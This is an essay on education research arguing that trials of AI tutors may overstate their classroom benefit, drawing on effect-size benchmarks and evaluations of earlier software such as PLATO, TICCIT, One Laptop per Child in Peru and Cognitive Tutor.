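# Why controlled trials of AI tutors may overstate classroom benefit: evidence from earlier classroom computing and tutoring software

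## What a trial of a tutor measures and what a school needs to know

An AI tutor is a program that coaches students using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so it can write its own replies to them. Intelligent tutoring systems, an older type of software, track a student's steps and show hints that people wrote in advance. Schools and universities have been trying out AI tutors since about 2023, and the first careful tests have produced very different results. Physicists at Harvard found that undergraduates learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-taught class, as measured by a test straight afterwards. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in eighteen Tennessee middle schools for two years and found that practice with the AI tutor Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to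 move an average pupil up two or three places in a group of 100.

Both results can be right. The two teams tested different tools on different students, and almost every choice they made in running the trials affected the size of the effect they measured.

### Random assignment and the unit of measurement

Students who choose to use a tutor are often keener than those who don't, and many would have scored higher anyway. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning students, classes or whole schools at random to use the tool or go without it. If there are enough of them, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce then comes from the tool or from something introduced with it. This establishes cause for those students under those conditions, but the effect may differ for other students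 elsewhere.

Because tests use different scales, researchers report the difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 20 points, a 2-point difference is 0.10 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

Kraft (2020) collected 747 randomised trials of education programmes that used standardised tests and found a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations (SD). Kraft proposed calling effects of 0.20 SD or more large. For comparison, ten- and eleven-year-olds in the United States gain about 0.40 SD or less over a school year from everything that happens to them in and out of school. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) reported that 36 per cent of effects were below 0.05 SD, and suspected that researchers had left many more failures unpublished.

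### Can it work, and will it work here?

The *Common Guidelines for Education Research and Development* (2013), issued by the two main US government funders of education research, the Institute of Education Sciences and the National Science Foundation, distinguishes efficacy trials from effectiveness trials. An efficacy trial tests a tool under favourable conditions, which may include students who are more alike than usual, better-trained staff and help from the developer. An effectiveness trial tests the tool in routine practice, where the developer gives no more help than any school would get and has no substantial part in the evaluation. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect an effectiveness trial to have an independent evaluator, less control by researchers and more uneven use of the tool.

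The funders intended efficacy trials to come first, with a good result justifying the expense of an effectiveness trial. This order makes sense because there is little point in trying a tutor across a district if it fails even with its makers present. But an efficacy trial tests whether a tool can work, while a head teacher planning next year's budget wants to know whether it will. Most of the difference between the two comes from a handful of choices.

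### The choices that move a result

Schools volunteer for trials when they expect to benefit, and researchers testing a new idea often recruit the students they think it will help most. Kraft adds that students who resemble each other have a narrower spread of scores, and dividing by this smaller standard deviation makes the same gain look bigger. In a trial of intensive tutoring for boys in struggling Chicago high schools, the gain was 0.23 SD when divided by the comparison group's standard deviation and 0.19 SD when divided by the national one.

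A trial's result also depends on dosage, meaning how much students use the tool. Left to themselves, most students hardly use it. The median American user of Khan Academy, the free practice site that makes Khanmigo, logs only a few hours a year. The best results for such platforms often come from a small minority of students who chose to use them heavily, a pattern that a writer cited by Oreopoulos and Low calls the "5 percent problem". Use rises when a school sets aside lesson time and a teacher runs the session. A school therefore needs to know who made the students in a trial log in. If it was a research assistant, a school without one should expect less use and a smaller benefit.

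When some students never use the tool, the same trial can produce two quite different figures. The effect of assignment, which researchers call "intent to treat", is the average over everyone given the tool, whether or not they used it. The effect on participants is an estimate for those who took part. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the effect of assignment by the share of students who took part, assuming that the offer alone did nothing for the others. The Chicago tutoring had an effect of 0.23 SD on the students who received it and 0.13 SD averaged over everyone offered it. Both figures are valid, but the smaller one is more relevant to a district that buys a licence for every pupil.

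A trial's result can depend as much on what the comparison students do in the same time as on the tool. In the American Perry Preschool study, almost all the comparison children stayed at home, while in the later study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, most went to another centre. Kraft gives this as one reason why Perry shows larger effects. When a tutor fills a free period, its measured effect includes the benefit of an extra mathematics lesson as well as any benefit of the tutor itself. In Tennessee the comparison classes already had small-group teaching and other practice software, which is much harder to improve on and probably closer to what most schools would give up.

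The choice of test can change a trial's result severalfold. Researchers, developers or teachers write local tests to match what they taught, while standardised tests are broad and written by people with no connection to the tool. Effects on closely matched tests are often two to four times those on broad state tests. In an extreme case from the 1980s, Benjamin Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago ran experiments in which children were tutored in probability or map-making for three or four weeks. The tutored children finished 2.0 SD ahead of those in ordinary classes. Kraft calculates that this is 8 to 20 times the effect that several recent studies found on standardised mathematics tests after a year of daily tutoring. A local test is the natural way to find out whether students learned the lesson, because a broad test includes many questions the lesson never covered. But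 a gain on a test of one month's probability lessons does not show a gain in mathematics as a whole.

Trials of AI tutors may also let students use the tool during the test, a problem that seldom arose with earlier software. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies pooled in two widely cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education. In one meta-analysis, 48 comparisons measured learning directly, and seven of those let the ChatGPT group use ChatGPT in the final test. In one such study, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand. This measures how well students perform with a chatbot, which may interest an employer, but finding out what they have learned requires a test they take without the AI tutor.

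Effects are usually largest when the programme ends and shrink over the following months and years, so a test at the end of the lesson will usually show a larger benefit than an examination the next summer.

Finally, it matters who runs the study. Developers know their product best, and they can train the teachers, fix faults overnight and write a test that suits it. They also want it to succeed. Even if everyone involved is honest, a school that buys the same product a year later will have a different experience.

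A short trial is also subject to the novelty effect, a gain that comes from a tool being new and fades as students get used to it. A two-week trial cannot distinguish this gain from a lasting one, so researchers need to continue the trial to see whether the advantage lasts. A tool's benefit can also grow over time because schools need practice in fitting it into the day. In Tennessee, the larger gains came in the second year.

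### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how quickly ordinary reductions in an effect compound. Suppose a tutor produces a gain of 0.40 SD on a local test, in a trial where every student used it. On a broad test the gain is only a quarter as large, or 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 SD. A district then buys the tutor for all its students. Half use it as the trial students did, and the other half ignore it and gain nothing, so the average effect of assigning the tutor is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 SD.

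With the same tutor, a middle-ranked student would reach about the 66th percentile based on the first figure and the 52nd based on the last.

The estimate of 0.05 assumes that the broad test registers a quarter of the gain, which is the low end of the range Kraft reports. If the test registered half, the estimate would be 0.10. Multiplying the factors also assumes that students who use the tool in the district gain as much, on average, as students in the trial did, which could easily be false. If the half who log in are the ones who get the most out of each hour, the true average is above 0.05, and if they only click through the exercises, it is below. The calculation also assumes that comparison students are doing the same thing in the trial and the district, and that students who ignore the tutor lose nothing, which would be untrue if it had replaced a lesson.

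An effect of 0.05 SD has some value, particularly if the tool is cheap, but it is very hard to detect. The number of students a trial needs grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect of 0.05 SD as reliably as one of 0.40 SD takes about 64 times as many students. A small trial in ordinary schools could miss the smaller effect, and people would conclude that the tutor had failed.

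### Medium and method

A trial can measure a gain without identifying what produced it. In 1983 Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, reviewed the research comparing teaching media and concluded that media are "mere vehicles that deliver instruction". Clark wrote that they affect achievement no more than the truck that brings the groceries affects our nutrition. When a new medium seemed to do better, its lessons also differed in method or content. A computer lesson might, for example, give instant feedback or more practice and time. On Clark's account, the advantage should disappear if the other class gets the same. Clark later turned this into a challenge, the "replaceability test". *The Media Debate* (Laing, 2015) describes its claim that any medium could be replaced by some other way of teaching with the same result.

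Robert Kozma, another researcher in educational technology, gave the best-known reply. In *Will Media Influence Learning?*, Kozma (1994) argued that Clark was wrong to separate media from methods, because in a good design the method depends on things that only some media can do. The main example was ThinkerTools, a program in which eleven- and twelve-year-olds pushed a dot around a screen with a joystick and watched it obey Newton's laws. Kozma's point was that a printed page cannot respond to a student in this way. After two months of daily lessons, 42 of the children were better at predicting how real objects move than physics students who were on average six years older and had studied from a textbook.

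Kozma's evidence is weaker than his argument. ThinkerTools came with its own curriculum of predictions, experiments and class debate, and the younger comparison group spent those two months on a unit about inventions, so the comparison cannot show how much the computer contributed. Kozma's other example, a series of videodisc stories for teaching mathematics, is little help on this question because both groups watched the video and only the teaching that followed differed. The group that worked through the problems inside the story averaged 58 per cent on a new problem, against 29 per cent for the other group, a result that fits Clark's position better than Kozma's. Clark (1994) replied to Kozma in the same issue of the journal with *Media will never influence learning*, and, as its title suggests, the two still disagreed.

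Research on ChatGPT has repeated the problem. In the larger of the two meta-analyses they examined, Lawson and colleagues could confirm that both groups had the same teaching methods, apart from ChatGPT itself, in only 11 of 63 comparisons. The methods clearly differed in 19, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. The published descriptions of the other 33 were too thin to judge. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, concluded that nobody can yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled figures might understate its benefits as easily as overstate them.

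If the tutor raises scores, it may not matter to a head teacher whether the software or the method inside it caused the gain. Clark accepted that the choice of medium affects what teaching costs, which matters here because intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year. A program that delivered even part of the same method for a few dollars would be worth having, but the school has to get the method along with the software. Potkalitsky points out in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that districts buy a platform and access to it, and rarely the tutor from the successful trial or the supervision around it.

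Kozma also objected, in a footnote, that the computers in the studies Clark reviewed were a less capable medium than those of 1994, so the results were a poor guide to what came next. Defenders of AI tutors would say the same today of all the software that came before large language models. That is a good defence if the earlier tools fell short because they could not do enough, but a weak one if the reason was that students seldom used them or that the comparison classes were learning just as much.

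## Computer terminals, classroom computers and laptops, 1970s to 2010s

Earlier teaching machines often disappointed schools, sometimes because they stood idle and sometimes because pupils who used them regularly scored no better than pupils without them. Better timetabling, more teacher training or quicker repairs may get idle machines used. But if pupils already use the machines regularly without scoring better, either the lessons are weak or the comparison class is learning just as much, and more hours of use will not help much.

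### PLATO: busy terminals, unchanged scores

The first large independent tests took place in American community colleges, two-year public colleges where many adults catch up on school mathematics and English. In the early 1970s the National Science Foundation funded trials of two computer systems, PLATO and TICCIT, and hired the Educational Testing Service (ETS) to evaluate both.

PLATO began at the University of Illinois in 1960 as a single terminal improvised from a used television set. By 1972 one large computer in Urbana could serve terminals in distant colleges over telephone lines, and instructors with no programming background could write lessons for it. *The PLATO system* (Driscoll, 1987) used the files of the university and its funders to trace PLATO's spread. It grew from ten terminals in 1972 to 950 in 1976. The Foundation committed $5 million, later $8 million, and the evaluation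 cost another $2 million.

ETS compared students who used PLATO with students who did not, testing both groups at the start and end of their courses. It also surveyed students and staff and watched people at the terminals. Instructors in accountancy, biology, chemistry, English and mathematics decided how much to use PLATO, if at all. ETS thought colleges would use the system this way in future, so the study resembled an effectiveness trial, although the staff in Urbana gave the colleges more help than an ordinary customer would get.

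The ETS report on the colleges, Appel and Murphy's *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College* (1977), concluded that PLATO had no effect on how many students dropped out and no significant effect on achievement. It did improve attitudes, and few students found it boring or dehumanising. The developers' final report, Slattow's *Demonstration of the PLATO IV Computer-Based Education System* (1977), was more confident. Written while ETS was still preparing its report, it stated that "all available evidence indicates that the system is effective educationally".

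Users liked PLATO. Creative Computing (1976) printed early survey results in which three-quarters of 42 instructors and two-thirds of about 500 students felt positive about it after a term, despite limited access and breakdowns. In a chemistry course at the university, 96 per cent of the students who answered a survey believed that PLATO had helped them learn. Every site funded by the Foundation kept the system after the funding ended. These results don't show whether students learned more, and the ETS tests suggest that on average they did not.

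Terminals can be busy even when each student spends little time on them. By 1976 the PLATO terminals were in use for more than a million hours a year, or roughly 1,000 hours each, but that total includes the hours of some 2,000 people who were writing lessons. In the autumn term of 1973 students spent a little over 20,000 hours on PLATO, and about 3,670 students took part during that academic year. If both totals cover the same people, students averaged five or six hours each in the term. That was early in the project and the colleges may have done better later, but a few hours spread over a term is not much.

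The lessons also varied in quality. Illinois had expected instructors to write their own, but most showed little interest, so the project hired full-time writers and kept the instructors as consultants. In 1973 ETS reviewers complained that the writers had picked the topics that were easiest to write. Some screens carried too much text for students who needed remedial help, and some of the mathematics was out of date. The Illinois team argued that an outside verdict was premature while writers were still revising the lessons, and wanted ETS to judge PLATO as a way of delivering lessons, whatever their quality. This is a fair point about the machine, but it is not much help to a college that has to teach with the existing lessons.

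PLATO did better when it was used for narrow tasks. In elementary schools it improved pupils' computation but not their grasp of mathematical concepts, and the reading lessons had a negative effect. Those schools were not typical, because the project recruited volunteer teachers and a group of Chicago schools dropped out before any terminals arrived. University physics students who used PLATO spent less time in class and did about as well in the final examination as those who did not, a benefit that a comparison of scores alone would miss.

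*Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills* (Anzalone and Conrad, 1984), a review for the US Agency for International Development, includes a later evaluation of longer PLATO use, in adult classes at Oklahoma skill centres. Over eighteen months, the evaluators compared students who had more than 20 hours of PLATO in a subject with those who had fewer and those who had none. Achievement was the same in all three groups. The PLATO users spent much more time in class and were perhaps a little less likely to leave. The study shows no sign of a benefit but cannot rule one out, because the hours were not assigned at random and the heavy users may have been weaker students who needed longer.

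Cost also held PLATO back. Its developers had hoped to bring the price down to 50 cents an hour. By Driscoll's figures, one remote terminal cost $4,150 a year before long-distance telephone charges, or about $4 an hour if used for 1,000 hours a year.

### TICCIT: higher scores for the few who finished

PLATO usually supplemented an instructor's course, whereas TICCIT was meant to teach the whole course. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering company, built TICCIT with Brigham Young University. A pair of minicomputers on campus, costing about $450,000, sent lessons to colour television sets. Students worked through algebra or English at their own pace, pressing keys marked RULE, EXAMPLE and PRACTICE to choose what to see next, and moved on when they had mastered a topic.

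*Evaluation of the TICCIT Computer-Assisted Instructional System in the Community College* (Alderman, 1978) reported ETS's comparison of TICCIT courses with ordinary lecture classes. Among students who completed the course, those taught with TICCIT had higher test scores. But in mathematics only about 16 per cent of the TICCIT students finished, against about 50 per cent in the lecture classes. The completion gap in English was smaller but also favoured the lectures.

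Because only 16 per cent of TICCIT students finished, against about half of those in lectures, comparing the finishers' scores can mislead. Suppose that TICCIT taught exactly as well as the lectures, and that the strongest students in each group were the ones who finished. If ability follows a normal distribution, the top 16 per cent average 1.52 SD above the mean and the top half average 0.80 SD, so the TICCIT finishers would lead by about 0.7 SD. In practice finishing also depends on jobs, children and patience, so ability matters less than this. But even if the correlation between ability and the tendency to finish were only 0.3, the false lead would still be about 0.2 SD, a large effect by Kraft's standard. Adjusting for students' initial scores removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from differences in determination or free time.

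The completion rates are a better guide because they include every student who enrolled. They are somewhat unfair to TICCIT, since more students will be unfinished at the end of term in a course that lets them set their own pace. *An exploratory study of the relationship between learner control patterns and course completion*, separate from the ETS evaluation, followed 148 community college students through an algebra course and an English course on TICCIT, and 67 of them finished within the eleven-week term. The researcher recorded every key the students pressed, hoping to find the study habits that led to success, but found that finishers and non-finishers were equally likely to use the patterns that had looked promising.

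PLATO's null result is easier to trust in this respect because PLATO left the dropout rate unchanged, so the two groups that took the final tests had lost similar shares of their students. TICCIT's scores are an early example of the "5 percent problem".

Most evaluations of the period were smaller and more favourable. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen pooled 59 college studies in 1980 and found an average gain on examinations of about 0.25 SD. The gain was about 0.5 SD when different instructors taught the computer class and the ordinary class, but only about 0.13 SD when the same instructor taught both. Richard Clark emphasised this difference in the 1983 review described earlier, because it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of computers came from better teachers or better-planned lessons.

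### Los Angeles: ten minutes a day

Pupils in the Los Angeles trial had to use the machines. Their schools gave them a daily slot in a computer room. The exercises came from the Computer Curriculum Corporation, founded by the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes. The software was simple drill and practice that set short questions in mathematics, reading or language, marked each answer at once and moved the pupil to harder or easier questions.

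The company had already published favourable results. *Evaluation studies of CCC elementary school curriculums* mostly used no control group. It looked instead for pupils who beat the normal progress of disadvantaged pupils, which is usually less than a year's learning in a calendar year. This approach is cheap, but it can make a product look more effective than it is. Schools often choose pupils for extra help because of a low test score, and some of those pupils scored low only because they were having a bad day. Their next score tends to be higher with or without a computer.

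Ragosta, Holland and Jamison (1982) designed a much stronger test for ETS and the Los Angeles school district. Over four years they randomly assigned pupils within the same schools to different subjects on the terminals, so children practising reading could serve as the comparison group for children practising mathematics. Both groups went to the computer room and used the new machines, so the novelty effect should largely cancel out. Pupils spent about ten minutes a day on a subject, or 30 hours over a 180-day school year, far more than most pupils now spend on Khan Academy.

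The researchers used tests matched to the exercises as well as a published standardised test, the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills. Gains were larger on the matched tests. On the standardised test, mathematics scores improved most clearly in computation, the skill that the terminals drilled, and this improvement grew as pupils spent more years in the programme. Scores for concepts and applications changed little. PLATO had produced the same pattern in elementary schools.

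Levin, Glass and Meister later used the Los Angeles results to compare the costs of several reforms. They estimated that ten minutes a day on the computers raised scores by an average of about 0.12 SD a year in mathematics and 0.23 SD in reading, both above Kraft's median. Per dollar, however, the computers produced much smaller gains than having older children tutor younger ones, at least in mathematics.

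In this case the benefit lasted for years in ordinary city schools and showed up on a broad test. Two features of the trial limit how widely the result applies. The schools had staffed computer rooms and protected time, which a district that only buys software may not provide. The pupils who did mathematics at the terminals also got ten more minutes of mathematics practice than the comparison pupils, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the computer from that of the extra practice. Worksheets might have produced some of the same benefit, but somebody would have had to mark them every day and choose the next ones.

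### Silicon Valley: computers that teachers left alone

By the late 1990s American schools had bought many computers, but few schools ran anything like the Los Angeles timetable. Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford, studied how teachers used computers in Silicon Valley, where equipment was plentiful and parents and local companies were keen. He interviewed teachers and watched lessons in preschools, two high schools and Stanford itself. In *Oversold and Underused* (2001), he estimated that fewer than one in ten teachers had students use computers in class at least once a week, and that well over half never did. Lessons that used computers mostly looked like ordinary lessons, with students typing up essays or searching for information.

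Most of the teachers had computers at home and used them to prepare lessons and write to colleagues, so fear of technology does not explain why they used computers so little in class. In 2001, Cuban, Heather Kirkpatrick and Craig Peck gave two explanations for what they called high access and low use. The first was that useful inventions spread slowly, and schools might need decades to reorganise themselves around computers, as factories had needed with electric motors. The second was that a high school teacher who sees five classes a day for fifty minutes each, with a syllabus to cover, has little time to look for software, book the computer room and keep the lesson going when the machines crash. Cuban had already described a similar pattern with film, radio and classroom television, which enthusiasts promised would transform teaching but most teachers used only occasionally.

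Henry Jay Becker replied in a 2000 paper subtitled "Is Larry Cuban Right?", which drew on a national survey of more than 4,000 teachers. Becker agreed that computers had not transformed most teaching. But use was much higher where teachers felt confident with computers, where the timetable allowed longer stretches of work, and where the classroom itself had several computers. On this view, use would rise as equipment and training improved.

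Both explanations fit the evidence of the time. Cuban studied a few schools closely, so his percentages may not hold elsewhere. Becker's survey was national but relied on teachers' own accounts. It also cannot show that putting computers in a classroom makes a teacher use them, because keen teachers may have been the ones who asked for them. Computers have since become cheaper, more reliable and far more common, as Becker expected, but access has still not guaranteed use. Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils in Tennessee made limited use of Khanmigo.

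The research in the Silicon Valley schools was not designed to measure whether frequent use raised scores, so it cannot show that computers fail to teach. It does show that, with so little use, the average effect across a whole school would have been close to zero even if the software had been excellent. The US government soon paid for a trial, which ran from 2004 to 2006, to find out whether scores rose when teachers did use reading and mathematics software.

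### Peru: laptops that pupils did use

One Laptop per Child began in 2005 with a plan by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to give every child in poor countries a cheap, sturdy laptop. Much of its philosophy came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the same university, who believed that children learn best by exploring and making things on a computer of their own. Papert had been a consultant to PLATO and had one of its terminals in his office. Peru became the programme's largest customer and sent many of its laptops to small rural schools.

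Cristia and colleagues worked with the Peruvian government on a randomised trial of about 320 of these schools, giving laptops to roughly two-thirds of them and leaving the rest as a comparison group. After about fifteen months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. Unlike the computers in some earlier programmes, the laptops did not sit idle, and pupils in the laptop schools used computers much more, both at school and at home. Mathematics and language scores did not improve, and neither did enrolment. The laptops held about 200 books, and many homes in these villages had hardly any, but the children did not read more.

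Records stored on the laptops help to explain this. Children mostly opened the word processor, the calculator, games, music and the programs for recording sound and pictures. Almost no school had an internet connection. Pupils had a good deal of freedom in using the laptops and received very little instruction with them. Teachers had attended a short training course, but the programme gave them no lessons linking the laptops to the mathematics and language syllabus.

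The trial did find that pupils in the laptop schools scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on general cognitive tests, including one of reasoning with patterns. Defenders of the programme could argue that school tests were the wrong measure, since Papert had never promised better scores on the existing curriculum. If children were learning to think more clearly or to teach themselves, the benefit might appear years later, in secondary school or at university.

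Cueto, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues tested this in *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), which followed 531 rural schools through ten years of administrative records. The schools that received laptops had no better academic results, and there was some evidence that their pupils moved through the grades more slowly. These pupils were no more likely to complete primary or secondary school or to enrol at university, but they did have better computer skills. Later surveys found no significant difference in cognitive test scores, despite the early advantage.

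The same surveys showed that teachers in the laptop schools had received some training, but their own digital skills had not improved and, like teachers in Silicon Valley, they made limited use of the technology in lessons. The children used the laptops, but their teachers mostly did not turn that use into work on mathematics and reading.

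## Cognitive Tutor and other intelligent tutoring systems

The laptops in Peru came with almost no mathematics instruction. Designers of intelligent tutoring systems tried to build tutoring into the software, so that a student stuck halfway through a problem would get help with that step.

Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem" gave intelligent tutoring systems a famous target. Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or sigmas, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so the problem was to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that computer tutors were solving it. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called his 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution".

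### Where the two sigmas came from

Bloom's two-SD figure rests almost entirely on short experiments in probability and map-making by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel (2024), in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, went back to their dissertations and found small, well-designed experiments with random assignment, not the weak studies he had expected. The tutored children did lead by two SDs, but they received other things besides tutoring.

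All the children took a quiz at the end of each unit. Tutored children who scored below 80 per cent in Anania's experiment, or 90 per cent in Burke's, got help with what they had missed and took a second quiz. Burke estimated that this gave the tutored children about an hour more teaching a week than children in ordinary classes. A third group learned in a class with the same kind of quizzes and corrections, a method known as mastery learning, and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes. Roughly half of Bloom's two sigmas therefore came from testing and correction, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutors. That 0.9 SD also includes the effect of training the tutors to ask leading questions, summarise often and give praise, because the other instructors did not get this training.

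Anania and Burke also picked topics that the children had never studied and tested them only on those topics, which makes a large gain easier to produce. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik pooled 65 studies of tutoring in 1982 and found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on standardised tests. Only one of the 65 studies, with 32 students, found an effect of two SD. Von Hippel puts the typical effect of intensive, well-designed tutoring on a broad test at about a third of an SD.

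This is a much lower target for software, and part of it looks easy to reach because a computer can set and correct one quiz after another at almost no cost.

### How Cognitive Tutor works

Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used of these systems, grew out of the work of John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon. In Anderson's theory, a skill such as solving equations is a collection of small rules, each of which a person has to practise. Carnegie Learning, a company that came out of the university, sells the software with textbooks as a full algebra course.

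Cognitive Tutor makes students work through a problem on screen in stages, whereas a worksheet might ask only for the answer. For example, if a plumber charges $40 for a visit plus $30 an hour and a customer has paid $130, the student works out how long the plumber stayed by writing an expression for the cost (30h + 40), setting it equal to 130, subtracting 40 from both sides and dividing by 30. The program models the skills in the problem with rules that a competent student would use and rules that produce common mistakes.

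Whenever the student enters a step, the program looks for a rule that would have produced it. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper call this model tracing in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. If a correct rule fits, the student carries on, even if the textbook would have used a different method. If the student types 40h + 30, the entry matches a known mistake, confusing the fixed charge with the hourly rate, and the program can show a message written for that mistake. A student who is stuck can ask for a hint, which usually starts as a general reminder and becomes more specific with each request. The drill software in Los Angeles, by contrast, could only mark a finished answer and choose the next question.

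The program also estimates, for each skill, the probability that the student has learned it. The usual method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. Call the current estimate p, the chance that a student who has the skill slips up s, and the chance that a student who lacks it guesses correctly g. After a correct step, the probability that the student already had the skill becomes

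p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

and after a wrong step it becomes

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The program then raises the figure slightly, because a student who lacked the skill may have learned it from that step. In a made-up but plausible example, p starts at 0.30, slips happen 10 per cent of the time and lucky guesses 20 per cent, and a student without the skill has a 15 per cent chance of learning it at each attempt. One correct step raises the estimate to 0.71, a second to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. A mistake on the first step would have lowered it to 0.19.

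Cognitive Tutor normally counts a skill as mastered when the estimated probability that the student knows it reaches 0.95. It keeps setting problems that use the student's weaker skills until the student has mastered every skill in the section, then opens the next section. A student who runs out of problems moves on even if some skills are not yet mastered. Teachers can also move students by hand, and schools can ask for sections to be left out or reordered.

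By 2010, more than 500,000 students in about 2,600 American schools had used a Cognitive Tutor course. In the standard course, students spend three lessons a week with a teacher and two with the software. Most trials of Cognitive Tutor therefore tested a new textbook and a new way of running lessons as well as a computer program, and they cannot separate the effects of the three.

### From Pittsburgh to Baltimore County

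In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) calculated the effects of the main trials on a common scale. The table lists the trials that ran in several schools for a term or more, except the largest.

| Trial | Students | Type of test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 1993–94, algebra | 590 | Local and standardised | 0.68 |
| Virginia Beach, 1999–2000, algebra | 445 | Standardised | −0.07 |
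| Moore, Oklahoma, 2000–01, algebra | 255 | Standardised | 0.40 |
| Miami, 2000–01, algebra | 777 | Standardised | 0.22 |
| Federal software trial, 2004–06, algebra | 775 | Standardised | −0.06 |
| Maui, Hawaii, 2005–06, algebra | 345 | Standardised | 0.03 |
| Baltimore County, 2005–08, geometry | 699 | Standardised | −0.19 |

The Pittsburgh study was close to an efficacy trial. The developers ran it in their own city, without random assignment, and the classes with the tutor also followed a new curriculum, the Pittsburgh Urban Mathematics Project. The figure of 0.68 SD is the average of a 0.99 SD lead on local tests of the kind of problem solving the course taught and a 0.36 SD lead on standardised multiple-choice tests. The smaller lead is still a large effect by Kraft's standard.

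The Moore trial produced the best result on a standardised test alone. Its lead author, Steven Ritter, worked for Carnegie Learning, but the trial used random assignment. It was the only one of 14 studies of the software in middle schools to meet the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that reviews education research. The Clearinghouse (2009) counted 426 pupils in the trial, 206 with the tutor and 220 without, but the effect was calculated from the scores of 153 and 102 pupils respectively. Scores are missing for about a quarter of the first group and more than half of the second, which could have biased the result in either direction.

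None of the next three trials found a benefit. In five high schools and a community college on Maui, students who used the algebra course for six months scored 0.03 SD above the comparison group. In the US government's trial of reading and mathematics software, algebra students who used Cognitive Tutor scored 0.06 SD below the comparison group (another table in the same article gives −0.10). In eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, students who took the geometry course scored 0.19 SD below the comparison group, enough to move a middle-ranked student down to about the 42nd percentile.

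Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper classify all three studies as true experiments, so weak design doesn't obviously explain the results. The choice of test may have mattered even among standardised tests. In Miami, students with the tutor were 0.22 SD ahead on one test but only 0.02 SD ahead on the statewide test, which their schools probably cared about more.

### RAND's trial in 147 schools

The largest trial cost the US Department of Education about $6 million. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recruited 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states. They matched similar schools and randomly chose which would adopt the Cognitive Tutor algebra course and which would keep their existing one. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) explains that Carnegie Learning and the researchers limited their help to what schools would ordinarily get, so this was an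 effectiveness trial.

Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), teachers had three days of training before the school year and a fourth during it, when the company's staff watched lessons and helped with problems. The comparison schools kept using algebra courses from established publishers, and students in both groups took the same published algebra test.

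In the first year, scores did not differ significantly between students with Cognitive Tutor and comparison students. In the second year, high-school students with Cognitive Tutor scored about 0.20 SD higher, enough to move a middle-ranked student to the 58th percentile. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* reports a similar second-year estimate for middle schools, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because the middle schools had fewer students (about 6,800, compared with 18,700 in the high schools).

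A gain of 0.20 SD on a broad test, in dozens of ordinary schools with no special help, is rare and twice Kraft's median. The company's press release, *Rare Government Study Concludes Curriculum Doubles Student Algebra Gains* (PR Newswire), claimed "tremendous academic improvements among middle and high school students". That overstates the middle-school evidence, and a school that dropped the course after one year would have seen little gain.

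The results may have differed between the years because teachers needed a year to learn how to use the product as its designers intended. An earlier study in Pittsburgh supports this. A teacher who knew one of the developers' geometry tutoring programs well walked around the room while students worked, helping some and challenging others, and his classes gained 0.96 SD. Two teachers new to the program marked papers while students used it, and their students did 0.23 SD worse than the comparison group.

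### Moving on without mastery

Cognitive Tutor recorded what students did, so researchers could check whether schools in the RAND trial had moved closer to the intended use. Israni and colleagues analysed the records of 4,460 students in the 18 high schools with the most complete data, about three-quarters of the high-school students given the tutor.

Students often left a section before meeting the software's criterion for mastery, and did so substantially more often in the second year, when the effect was larger. The median student's time on the software fell from about 33 hours in the first year to about 24 in the second, and the number of problems worked through fell from 309 to 228. Two 45-minute periods a week over a 36-week school year would come to 54 hours. Use rose, however, in Michigan, Louisiana and Connecticut.

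In the first year, most students followed the standard order of topics and stopped at different points. In the second, many skipped ahead, partly because schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky had asked for customised versions to fit state standards or exam dates. The median student saw ten units in the second year, up from nine, despite doing fewer problems.

Teachers also moved students out of sections by hand. Israni and colleagues found signs that some did this to help struggling students catch up with the class, some to let students skip material that was too easy, and some to get whole groups through topics before a state examination. These are good reasons for a teacher with thirty students and a fixed syllabus, but the practice conflicts with mastery learning, which requires students to stay with a topic until they have learned it.

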